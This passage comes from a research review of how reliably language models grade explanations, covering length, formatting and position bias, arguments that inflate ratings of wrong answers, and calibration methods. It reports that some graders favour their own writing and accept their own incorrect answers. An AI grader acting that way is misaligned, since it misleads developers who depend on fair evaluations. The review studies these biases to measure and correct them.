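| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik's figures for length come from only 50 pairs, so they could be off by about 0.27 in either direction. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter ones could be due to chance. The preference can also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o's figure rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik asked it to analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict.

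In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better. Every grader picked the longer answer at least 88% of the time. A bias toward length could by itself explain Llama's result. GPT-4o and Claude hadn't favoured padding, so their choices probably reflect the content missing from the shorter answer.

The two studies' results differ partly because they used different kinds of answer pairs. In an ordinary pair, one answer is often better for reasons unrelated to length, so a preference for length can change the verdict only when the answers are close in quality. Soumik's pairs were meant to give the grader no other reason to prefer one answer, so even a weak preference for length could determine the verdict.

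This probably isn't the whole explanation. If a fifth of the MT-Bench pairs were equally good and Llama's preference of 0.44 affected only those, the correlation over all pairs would still be almost 0.09, about 80 times the published figure. Even a grader that ignored length should show some correlation if thorough answers tend to be both longer and better. Correlations this close to zero could come from a mistake in the calculation. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and if their program matched the verdicts from the swapped pairs with the length differences from the original order, any length preference would cancel out.

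Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single pairwise prompt. Soumik's test is smaller but gives better evidence on padding because it holds the content roughly constant.

### Formatting

The preference for Markdown was stronger than the preference for length in four of the five graders, and about as strong in Llama. Soumik showed each pair in both orders, so the position of the answers can't explain it.

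Markdown may be easier to read, in which case the graders would be right to prefer it. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the graders picked it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs and GPT-4o picked it in 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as expected by chance. The sample is tiny, and the grader at 73% may not differ much from people in general, but 97% is clearly too high.

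The preference for Markdown also depended on the subject. On factual questions, Claude chose Markdown every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred it (+0.90). On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Explanations of commonsense answers are more like answers to factual questions than like stories, so the figures for factual questions are probably the better guide.

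ACORN can't reveal this problem because its explanations are short passages of plain prose. But the problem could easily arise in practice if a developer compares a chatbot that answers in bullet points with crowdworkers, or with an older model that writes in sentences.

### When is a preference for length an error?

People also tend to give longer explanations higher ratings. In Wardatzky and colleagues' study of film recommendations, an explanation's word count had a rank correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings and 0.51 with the graders'. Both also gave higher ratings to texts that were harder to read according to a standard formula, with correlations of 0.31 for people and 0.53 for graders.

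Length itself may not raise ratings. Wardatzky and colleagues compared five types of explanation, with 20 examples of each, and the one-sentence baseline was the shortest and lowest rated type. If the 20 baseline explanations had the lowest ratings and length made no difference among the other 80, the correlation between length and rating would still be 0.48. The baseline also contained less information than most other types, so people and graders may have marked it down for what it left out.

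A preference for longer explanations is often justified. New information was the best predictor of star ratings among ACORN's criteria, and conveying it takes words, so a grader whose ratings didn't correlate with length would probably be a bad one.

A preference for longer explanations becomes an error when the extra words add nothing that the rubric rewards. Suppose the explanation for the mosquito item says only that mosquitoes are common in the woods. A good grader should raise its rating if the explanation also says that they are rare indoors, because that rules out the couch. It should not raise its rating for adding that mosquitoes are insects and that many people enjoy camping, since these facts make the explanation longer but no better.

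Few teams can edit every explanation this way, but a team with human ratings can subtract the human rating from the grader's and check whether the difference increases with length:

grader's rating − human rating = a + b × number of words

Here *a* captures any general strictness or leniency. A positive *b* means the grader rewards length more than people do, and a negative *b* means it rewards length less. The film study shows little sign of a difference, since the two correlations with length are nearly the same. This test can't detect padding that raises people's grades as much as the grader's. For that, the team needs edited pairs like Brassard's or Soumik's.

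GPT-4o was stricter than people about unnecessary information in ACORN, while the graders in Porbeck and colleagues' study of software failures were more lenient than people about brevity. Because the direction of the error varies, a team has to test its own grader on its own kind of explanation before correcting for length.

### Position

In pairwise grading, the verdict can depend on which explanation comes first. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a grader without a position bias should choose the first answer half the time. They define the bias as

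position bias = |share of verdicts for the first answer − 0.5|

The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and was below 0.06 for 17 of the 21 graders. Models from the same company can differ greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, about 60 times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Norman and colleagues report that swapping the answers changes 19% of Qwen's verdicts. This would be consistent with the 0.192 figure if 0.192 were the whole gap between the two positions, with one winning about 60% of the time and the other 40%. Taken literally, 0.192 means that answers in one position won 69% of the time, which, without ties, would require swapping to change at least 38% of the verdicts. Even the smaller bias could mislead a developer. If a grader favoured the first position this much and a new model's explanations always came first, the new model would win 60% of the comparisons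 against an equally good one.

Showing each model first equally often removes this advantage, but the order can still affect individual verdicts. Kimi K2.5 had a position bias of only 0.004, yet swapping the answers changed about 10% of its verdicts. Some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they cancelled out in the average. Some may have been random, since the model didn't always repeat its verdict when the order stayed the same.

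Repeated runs in the same order can't reveal a position bias. Qwen had the strongest position bias of the 21 graders, but its agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.992 (Krippendorff's alpha), the highest that Norman and colleagues measured.

The order of the answers matters more on some tasks than on others. On average, swapping the answers changed 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the grader has to find the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini changed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 2% of their verdicts on JudgeBench, fewer than on MT-Bench.

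Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five graders, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the two answers in each pair were identical, and a grader that detects this can call a tie. Developers usually have to compare different explanations of similar quality, which is a harder test.

### A model's own writing

Developers often use one model both to write explanations and to grade them, which is risky if models favour their own writing. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) credit Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) with the early evidence that models can recognise their own text and tend to choose it. But a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so the choice isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

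Yang and colleagues therefore compared only answers of similar quality. Twenty models responded to the same 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. One such pair recommended soaking the showerhead in a bag of vinegar.

Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one by another model, once in each order. Yang and colleagues counted a choice only if the model made it both times, and subtracted a baseline:

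self-preference = share of pairs in which it chooses its own answer − baseline

The baseline comes from pairs of answers by two other models. The researchers pick one answer in each pair in advance and measure how often the grader chooses it in both presentation orders. The table shows five of the results.

| Grader | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
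| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had almost no preference. Seven models were poor graders, since they picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers, five favoured other models' answers, and two had almost no preference. Models that wrote better answers weren't reliably fairer graders.

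Subtracting the baseline does not remove a general preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose a grader favors bullet points and is the only model that uses them. It will choose its own answer every time because of them. When it compares two other models' answers, it will choose the designated one about half the time, whatever styles it favors, because either answer can be the designated one. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a self-preference of about 0.5, even if the grader can't recognize its own answers.

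A better baseline would be how often other graders choose the same answers. If they also chose LongCat's answers over equally good ones 74% of the time, its apparent self-preference would be a preference shared by other graders for the way LongCat writes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of a grader's training can both influence self-preference.

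A model that unfairly favours its own explanations is a bad choice of grader, whether it recognises them as its own or just favours their style. The cause matters when a developer chooses a replacement, because a different model that favours the same style would give those explanations the same advantage.

There is little evidence on explanations in particular. About a sixth of the requests in Yang and colleagues' study asked for an explanation, but their two tables of results by type of request contradict each other. Brassard had GPT-4o grade explanations of BCOPA answers written by five GPT models, including GPT-4o itself. Every model from GPT-3.5 onwards scored close to the maximum on nearly all criteria, so any preference GPT-4o had for its own writing would have been hard to detect.

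## Can a convincing explanation earn a high grade for a wrong answer?

Suppose a model picks the couch as the cause of the mosquito bites and explains that a sleeping man doesn't swat insects away, so a mosquito that gets in through an open window can bite him several times. This explanation is factually correct, well written, relevant and informative. Its "supports" label under ACORN's rubric would be (a), which reveals the mistake only to someone who knows that the answer is (b). A grader that finds the argument persuasive might give it four stars.

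### Arguments for and against an answer

The best evidence that arguments can sway a grader comes from *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a short argument changes how plausible an answer seems. The team took 100 questions from its earlier study of answer keys, half from Social IQa and half from CommonsenseQA. For each question, it kept the answer marked correct in the key and one randomly chosen wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of the 200 answers, with each argument limited to two sentences. The team instructed it to defend the assigned side "no matter what" and to be as creative as necessary.

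Raters saw one answer at a time, with the supporting argument, the opposing argument or both, and rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer under each of these three conditions, which produced 3,000 new ratings. The human ratings without an argument came from the earlier study. Seventeen language models rated the answers under all four conditions, which produced another 13,600 ratings. The team analysed the eight OpenAI models separately in case they favoured arguments written by GPT-4o.

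The table gives the average ratings over the two benchmarks.

| Raters | Answer | No argument | Supporting | Opposing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Correct | 4.23 | 3.88 | 3.00 | 3.53 |
| | Wrong | 2.38 | 2.84 | 1.91 | 2.32 |
| OpenAI models | Correct | 4.14 | 4.40 | 2.42 | 3.57 |
| | Wrong | 2.25 | 3.21 | 1.50 | 2.46 |
| Other models | Correct | 3.58 | 3.95 | 2.43 | 3.24 |
| | Wrong | 2.42 | 3.29 | 1.97 | 2.68 |

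Supporting arguments raised the average plausibility rating of wrong answers by 0.46 points among people and by about twice as much among the models. For correct answers, the models' ratings rose by 0.26 and 0.37 points, while people's fell by 0.35.

An argument for a correct answer can make people doubt it. In one item, a teacher plays an upright piano and explains a song to her students, and the answer is "music room". When GPT-4o argued that this was plausible because schools usually keep their pianos there, people's average rating fell by a full point. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. People expect a speaker to say as much as necessary and no more, so they may take an argument that something obvious is "plausible" to mean that it is at most plausible.

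The rating scale may have added to this effect, because a 3 is labelled "plausible". If people took the argument as a recommendation to give a 3, their low ratings would rise and their high ratings would fall, as they did. The models don't seem to have read the arguments that way, because their ratings of correct answers moved further from 3. A simple way to test this would be to use arguments that call the answer "very likely".

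People's ratings with and without arguments came from separate studies, so another possible explanation is that the raters who saw arguments were stricter. If they were stricter by a third of a point, supporting arguments would have left people's ratings of correct answers unchanged and raised those of wrong answers by about 0.8, similar to the effect on the models' ratings.

After reading an argument, people weren't clearly better than the models at telling correct answers from wrong ones. People rated correct answers 1.85 points higher than wrong ones without arguments, but only 1.04 points higher with supporting arguments. The gap shrank from 1.89 to about 1.2 for OpenAI's models and from 1.16 to 0.66 for the other models. People did resist some bad arguments. One question was what Quinn would want to do next after moving to a new house, and one wrong answer was "reload his things". GPT-4o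 argued that reloading could be part of unpacking. With that argument, the models' ratings of the answer rose by a point, while people's fell by 1.2.

Opposing arguments had a larger effect, lowering the ratings of correct answers by 1.2 points among people and 1.7 among OpenAI's models. Some of these arguments were poor. One question is about what Riley needs to do before covering their arms with a blanket, and the correct answer is to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that Riley already has the blanket, which ignores the word "before". People's average rating still fell by 3.2 points, more than twice the drop in the models' average.

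When raters saw both arguments, their ratings mostly fell between those for each argument alone. Ratings of correct answers fell in all three groups, and the models' ratings of wrong answers rose slightly. Palta and colleagues suggest that the effects of the two arguments may average out, or that each argument may discourage raters from using one end of the scale.

They also report a "strong anchoring effect", meaning that ratings changed less when an answer had seemed plausible from the start. But their regression coefficients for the initial rating range from −0.23 to −0.65, so with the same kind of argument, an answer that started one point above another ended only 0.35 to 0.77 points above it. The arguments seem to have weakened first impressions, although some of this narrowing could be noise, because an answer that got an unusually high rating the first time will tend to get a lower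 one the next.

### From rating answers to grading explanations

A grader usually sees the answer and the explanation in the same prompt, as the models did here, so its judgment of the answer is unlikely to be independent of the explanation. If the prompt doesn't identify the correct answer, a good argument for the couch may make the couch seem a more likely cause than it otherwise would.

Raters in the study judged only the answers, so it doesn't show that the explanation would get a high grade. A grader could raise the couch's rating from 2 to 3 and still consider the argument weak. The raters also saw each answer on its own, while ACORN's graders see all the options and can compare the couch with the camping trip. The prompts told the models to take the argument into consideration, so their ratings may have changed partly because they were following that instruction.

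Changing one's mind can also be reasonable. Someone who hadn't thought of open windows should consider the couch a little more likely after reading about them. But GPT-4o would have written an argument for any answer, so the fact that it wrote one was no evidence that the answer was right. The same is true of a model that picks an answer and then justifies it.

ACORN's contrast criterion could make the problem worse. Suppose the explanation for the couch adds that campers usually bring insect repellent. It now addresses the other answer, so it gets a "yes" for contrast, which usually counts in an explanation's favour. It also now argues against the correct answer, and opposing arguments changed ratings the most.

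### Questions the grader can't answer

A grader that knows the right answer should be harder to mislead. *No Free Labels* (2025) measured how much this matters, though for answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance rather than commonsense explanations. The researchers collected human verdicts on 1,200 responses by language models. They also had each grader answer the questions and recorded which it got right. The graders then marked the responses as correct or incorrect under three conditions: without a reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a person.

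The table shows the kappa between each grader and the human verdicts in pointwise grading.

| Grader | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Couldn't answer: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
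| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Without a reference, the graders did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. A human-written reference raised their kappas by 0.47 to 0.65 on these questions, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 on questions they could answer. With a good reference, the grader only has to compare two texts instead of solving the problem. A grader's own answer was a poor substitute, which makes sense because it was wrong on these questions.

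A good reference could also make up for a weaker model. Across all questions, the small Qwen model had a kappa of 0.63 when given human-written references, while GPT-4o had 0.52 when using its own answers as references. In pairwise grading, however, GPT-4o had the higher kappa, 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

The study probably overstates the benefit of human-written references somewhat, because the people who judged the responses used the same references. They had to treat each reference as correct, even if they found an error in it. A model grader given that reference would therefore be counted as agreeing with them even when both wrongly rejected an unusual but valid response. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the researchers had checked the references carefully.

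Correctness matters most in a reference. In a comparison limited to questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked. That difference could be due to chance. The kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.50 with a reference for a different question, and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

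Wrong references also occur by accident, as Palta and colleagues' earlier study of commonsense answer keys showed. Because of a sign error, one of MT-Bench's original references lists 0 as the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, so a grader that relied on the reference would reject every correct response. GPT-4o sometimes overruled a bad reference, even though it had been told that the reference was always correct. In one case, the reference contained a mix-up between two kinds of retirement product, and GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct response. None of the other graders did this.

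Few explanations may fall in the right half of the table, because current models can answer most commonsense questions, but the grader and the writer may get the same questions wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and the grader also has an error rate of 5%. If their errors are unrelated, the grader will be wrong about only two or three of those 50 questions. If the same model does both jobs, it may be wrong about nearly all of them, and will then be grading its own arguments for answers it would give again. *No Free Labels* found that graders wrongly accepted their own incorrect responses more often than other models' incorrect responses. The difference was largest when graders had no reference answer or used their own, and human-written references reduced it.

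### Convincing but unfaithful

Even when an answer is correct and its explanation convincing, the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the answer. For example, one question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o argued both for this answer, because a bedroom is private, and against it, because people in many households share bedrooms. The prompt determined which side GPT-4o argued each time, so neither argument shows why GPT-4o itself would choose or reject "bedroom", and a rater who sees only one argument cannot tell that its side was assigned.

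ACORN's "supports" criterion catches the most obvious failures. If an explanation supports a different answer from the one the model gave, Brassard and colleagues treat that as a sign that the explanation is unfaithful. Graders apply this criterion well, so a team can cheaply check thousands of explanations, but a person should still read the ones the grader flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 explanations support an answer that the model didn't give, and the grader misreads 3% of explanations. It will correctly flag about 19 of the 20 but wrongly flag about 29 of the other 980.

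A model that always picks the second option would still pass. The simplest way to expose it is to swap the options in the mosquito item and ask again. The model will then choose the couch and explain that choice just as fluently. This test works because it shows how the model responds to a changed input, which a grader can't learn from reading one explanation.

Two recent benchmarks test graders on unfaithful reasoning, but they define it differently. *C2-Faith* (2026) calls a chain of reasoning faithful if it supports its answer and doesn't merely sound plausible. The researchers took chains they had verified and either replaced a step with one that doesn't follow from the steps before it or deleted a known share of the steps. Graders were much worse at locating a bad step than at detecting that the chain contained one, and they consistently overestimated how complete the shortened chains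 were.

A similar failure could easily occur with short explanations. If someone deletes the statement that mosquitoes are rare indoors, a grader that already has this information may supply it, miss the omission, and give the explanation credit for a reason it doesn't contain. The grader would then be too lenient with explanations that leave out a step, even if it could detect every false statement. Even a grader with a perfect score on *C2-Faith* couldn't tell whether a complete and valid chain was the model's actual reasoning or was made up afterwards.

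*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tests whether detectors can tell if an individual chain of reasoning is faithful to the model's internal reasoning. It contains over 1,000 chains by four models, and experts labelled more than 300 of them as unfaithful. Each label comes with a cause and evidence from particular steps. A detector that called every chain faithful would agree with the experts about 70% of the time, so raw agreement would be a misleading measure of success.

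Experts who label a reasoning chain can spot a conclusion that contradicts earlier steps, but they can't see a cause that left no trace in the text, such as a habit of choosing the second option. A grader that matched the experts perfectly would miss the same causes. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that measured faithfulness also depends on the classifier used to detect it, so one classifier's figure isn't enough to show that a model's explanations are faithful.

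### Highly rated but no more useful

People's ratings may also fail to show whether an explanation helps anyone answer the question. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared explanations from two versions of the small model GPT-2, one trained only to write explanations and the other trained to judge the answer as well. Three of the researchers rated a sample of each version's explanations for ECQA, one of the datasets in ACORN. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation gave a valid line of reasoning, instead of using a star scale.

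The team then gave the explanations to a second small model, BERT, which used them to choose among five answers. The table shows the shares of "yes" ratings and BERT's accuracy after training on explanations from the same source.

| Source of the explanations | Supports the label | Factually correct | Valid reasoning | New information | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA's human writers | 68% | 59% | 49% | 17% | 94.5% |
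| GPT-2, explanations only | 51% | 44% | 29% | 13% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2, both tasks | 32% | 33% | 11% | 21% | 46.8% |
| No explanation | – | – | – | – | 33.8% |

Raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in explanations from the first version of GPT-2 as in those from the second, yet both sets of explanations helped BERT about equally. Kunz and colleagues suggest that the second version's invented statements sometimes contained useful hints. In one example, the question is how an archaeologist felt about seeing fake artifacts, and the answer under review is "painful memories". The first version wrote that painful memories are not a feeling, which is sensible but adds little. The second wrote that a person who fears being embarrassed "is called a bad person". This is nonsense, but its mention of fear and embarrassment might point BERT towards another answer.

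The paper's title overstates its results. The human-written explanations had the highest ratings for valid reasoning and were also by far the most useful to BERT, so ratings and usefulness gave different rankings only for the two versions of GPT-2. The benefit of the human-written explanations may also be partly an artefact. Raters found valid reasoning in only half of them, yet BERT chose correctly almost every time it was given one. Some of ECQA's explanations just state that an option is not correct, which gives BERT the answer without explaining anything.

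The models are also very old, and BERT needed training to use the explanations. When BERT had been trained only on human-written explanations, GPT-2's explanations lowered its accuracy to 25.3% and 23.1%, worse than with no explanation. A person reading an explanation once, without such training, might be misled by the same invented details that helped BERT.

In the study of software failures, by contrast, fixes based on highly graded explanations succeeded much more often, although easy bugs may account for part of the difference. Whether a grade predicts usefulness therefore seems to depend on the task and on who uses the explanation. To test whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes, a developer could show people correct and incorrect answers, with and without explanations, and count the mistakes they catch. If the explanations make people accept more wrong answers, a high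 average star rating is a warning sign.

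## What makes the grades more reliable?

A remedy helps only if it matches the grader's error.

### Running the grader more than once

Suppose a grader's average over many runs differs from the right grade by b, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of s. The typical error of an average of k runs is then

error = √(b² + s² / k)

Suppose the mosquito explanation deserves five stars and a grader gives it 4.5 on average, with a standard deviation (s) of 0.6 stars between runs. The typical error is then 0.78 stars for one run, 0.58 for the average of four and 0.50 for the average of a hundred. Averaging a hundred runs removes nearly all the random variation, but the half-star bias remains.

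In Frohn's study of students' mathematical explanations, the models' scores varied little at random between calls, so taking a vote over seven calls hardly helped. Spending the same money differently could have improved accuracy more. The table uses list prices from March 2026 and assumes that seven calls cost seven times as much as one.

| Grader | Calls | Built-in reasoning | Kappa with people | Cost of 1,000 grades |
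|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1 | none | 0.75 | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | none | 0.70 | $3.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | none | 0.71 | $22.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | low | 0.76 | $3.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | low | 0.79 | $3.88 |

One GPT-5.4 call with reasoning set to low agreed better with people than seven calls without reasoning, at less than a fifth of the cost. But the same setting reduced kappa by about 0.05 for GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, and more reasoning made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

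Repeated runs are more useful when false alarms vary randomly from run to run. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 graders that look for failures in the output of MagicSchool's AI products for teachers. Only 0.6% of the graders' flags were correct. The company then counted an output as a failure only if all of several repeated runs failed it. It also chose the model for each grader separately and softened the rubrics. Together, these changes removed 99% of the confirmed false alarms and raised the share of correct flags to 49%.

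Requiring every run to agree before flagging a text reduces false alarms, but it also misses more real failures. If a grader wrongly flags a good text in 20% of runs, and the runs are independent, three runs will all flag it only 0.8% of the time. But if the grader catches a real failure in 90% of runs, all three will catch it only 73% of the time. MagicSchool checked for missed failures with a synthetic set of egregious ones, and the final graders caught them all, but that set can't show how many subtle failures the graders miss. Because the company combined three changes, the result also doesn't show how much the repeated runs contributed.

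### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Removing a grader's bias requires human ratings. The simplest method is to run the grader on an anchor set, a set of explanations that people have also rated, and compare the two average ratings. If people give these explanations 3.4 stars on average and the grader gives them 2.9, the team adds half a star to every later grade.

Sunkavalli tested this and other adjustments on the Portuguese exam essays, calibrating each model on some human-scored essays and measuring its error on 400 others. These tests came after the preregistered analysis, so they are exploratory. The errors are averages over the models, in points out of 1,000.

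| Adjustment | Human-scored essays used | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant offset | 10 | 167 |
| Constant offset | 30 | 162 |
| Constant offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough for most of the improvement, because an average difference can be estimated from few examples. The linear adjustment can also stretch or compress the scale, but its advantage over the constant offset was within the noise. The equipercentile method matches ranks, so an essay at the top of the grader's range gets a score from the top of the human range. It did worse because 100 essays are too few to estimate such a flexible curve well.

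No method came close to removing the error. A constant offset can't change how a grader ranks essays, and some of the remaining error comes from the human scores.

The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. A constant offset based on 100 essays cut Nova Lite's wrongful fails from 56% of all the essays to 10%, but raised its wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. The calibrated model still misjudged 26% of the essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models is fit to make such decisions alone. One set of English essays had two human raters. With the second rater's scores as the standard, the first wrongly failed 4% of the essays. The median for uncalibrated models was 66%.

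An offset is also specific to the rubric. When the models gave the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model. A team that rewrites its rubric therefore has to measure the offset again, even if the explanations are the same.

### Why examples in the prompt work differently

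A team can put human-rated examples in the prompt instead of adjusting the scores, and let the grader infer the standard from them. Brassard tried this in her thesis, using up to 200 examples to make a grader match individual ACORN raters, but the examples amplified the grader's leniency until its grades made no sense.

Adding half a star to every grade leaves the order of the explanations unchanged, but adding graded examples to the prompt can change any part of the grading. Examples from a lenient rater may make the model more lenient, but the prompt doesn't specify by how much, so the model can overshoot. It may also start to grade other criteria differently, including those on which it already agreed with people.

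Examples can, however, help a grader make distinctions that arithmetic adjustments to its scores cannot, such as which details people consider unnecessary. They are therefore worth trying when a grader ranks explanations badly. The team can then correct any remaining bias with an offset.

### Noticing that the grader has changed

Human markers can become stricter over time. High-stakes exams guard against this by mixing in answers with known scores, as Nagl (2026) notes in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers. The same idea works for a model. Sunkavalli had the old and new versions of each grader score the same essays, then tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would produce.

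Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. A sample this small is enough because both versions grade the same essays, so differences in quality between essays don't affect the comparison. With 20 essays, the average difference between versions has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points, so a shift of 133 points is easy to detect. The smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

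A team can detect a shift without human scores, and without access to the old version if it has saved the old grades. It needs human scores to correct the shift. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points on average. Any single calibration would usually be within 13 points of the truth, or about 0.05 stars on a five-star scale.

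Watching kappa is a less efficient alternative. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift only 77% of the time.

### One criterion per call

Calibration won't help if a grader's scores for separate criteria are too strongly correlated, because each score may be right on average. This problem is called halo, and Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between skill scores that the essays' overall quality and the grader's severity don't explain. When six cheap models rescored 125 essays with a separate call for each of the five skills, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six models. Scoring the skills separately took five times as many calls.

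Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, give another reason to separate criteria. They had models check whether AI responses broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then with a larger set that included it. One response told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and didn't suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked only that rule, but found no violation when it checked the whole set. When models' verdicts were inconsistent, they were almost always more lenient with the larger set, and the inconsistencies became more common in every model as the set grew.

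ACORN's results seem to favor grading criteria together instead, since a single call for all eight had the highest correlation with human labels. Eight criteria are few compared with a long rulebook, so leniency may have had little effect. The human labels may also contain a halo effect, because ACORN's raters filled in all eight criteria on one form, and a grader with a similar halo effect would match them better. In that case, separate calls could reduce the correlation with human labels while grading each criterion more accurately.

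One compromise is to show the grader the full rubric in every call but ask for only one label. The definitions could still clarify each other, and earlier labels couldn't influence later ones. Neither study tested this, but a team with an anchor set could do so in an afternoon.

### Prompts and procedures against bias

Soumik compared nine strategies for reducing bias in pairwise graders, using the same five models as in the tests of length and formatting. A low-cost combination called Combined Budget did best. On 400 comparisons from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%. Another strategy raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points.

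Nine strategies and five models give up to 45 results to test, and about two would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no strategy worked. Soumik therefore applied a stricter threshold, which only those three gains passed. Combined Budget's 4.5-point gain for Llama 3.3 70B fell short of it. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and could be due to chance.

Soumik's main practical conclusion is that a mid-priced model with the right strategy can outperform an expensive one. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that such a model can do about as well for much less money. Flash beat Claude by six comparisons out of 400, which could easily be luck, but it cost about a fifteenth as much ($0.001 per comparison against $0.015).

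Agreement can also rise without a bias shrinking. Flash's kappa of 0.549 at 71.0% raw agreement implies chance agreement of about 36%, so the comparisons probably included ties as a third label. A strategy that led a grader to call more ties could improve agreement even if the grader still preferred bullet points. A team can check whether the bias has shrunk by rerunning pairs with the same content but different length or formatting.

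### Panels of different models

Different models have different biases, so averaging grades from several models should cancel out more error than averaging repeated calls to one model. Based on Sunkavalli's variance components, the average of three runs of one randomly chosen model would typically be an estimated 92 points away from the average of all such models. With the same number of calls, the average of one run from each of three randomly chosen models would typically be 57 points away.

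A larger panel gets closer to that average, not to the human scores, which were 88 points higher, so it still needs calibration.

Models also share mistakes. If every pair of graders has the same correlation ρ between their errors, k graders are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about one and a half. Frohn cites a study by Xue and colleagues (2026) in which a panel of five different models scored short answers better than five calls to one model. Even so, the panel's average agreement with people, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was at most 0.60.

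Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to graders whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops three versions of one model from outvoting two unrelated ones. But agreement alone is a risky basis for the weights, because two accurate graders will also agree. A team with an anchor set can compare the graders' errors instead.

When several models grade the same output, how their votes are combined can matter more than how many votes there are. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, a panel of 14 models judged whether other models' outputs were valid. Majority voting reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid outputs from 17.6% to 14.8%. A "minority veto", which rejects an output if even a few models reject it, reduced that error to 2.8%.

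The veto presumably worked because most of the models accepted too much. MagicSchool's graders rejected too much, so it made it harder to reject an output, which also worked. A team therefore has to know whether its graders are too strict or too lenient before it chooses a voting rule, and that again takes human ratings.

### A model beside human raters

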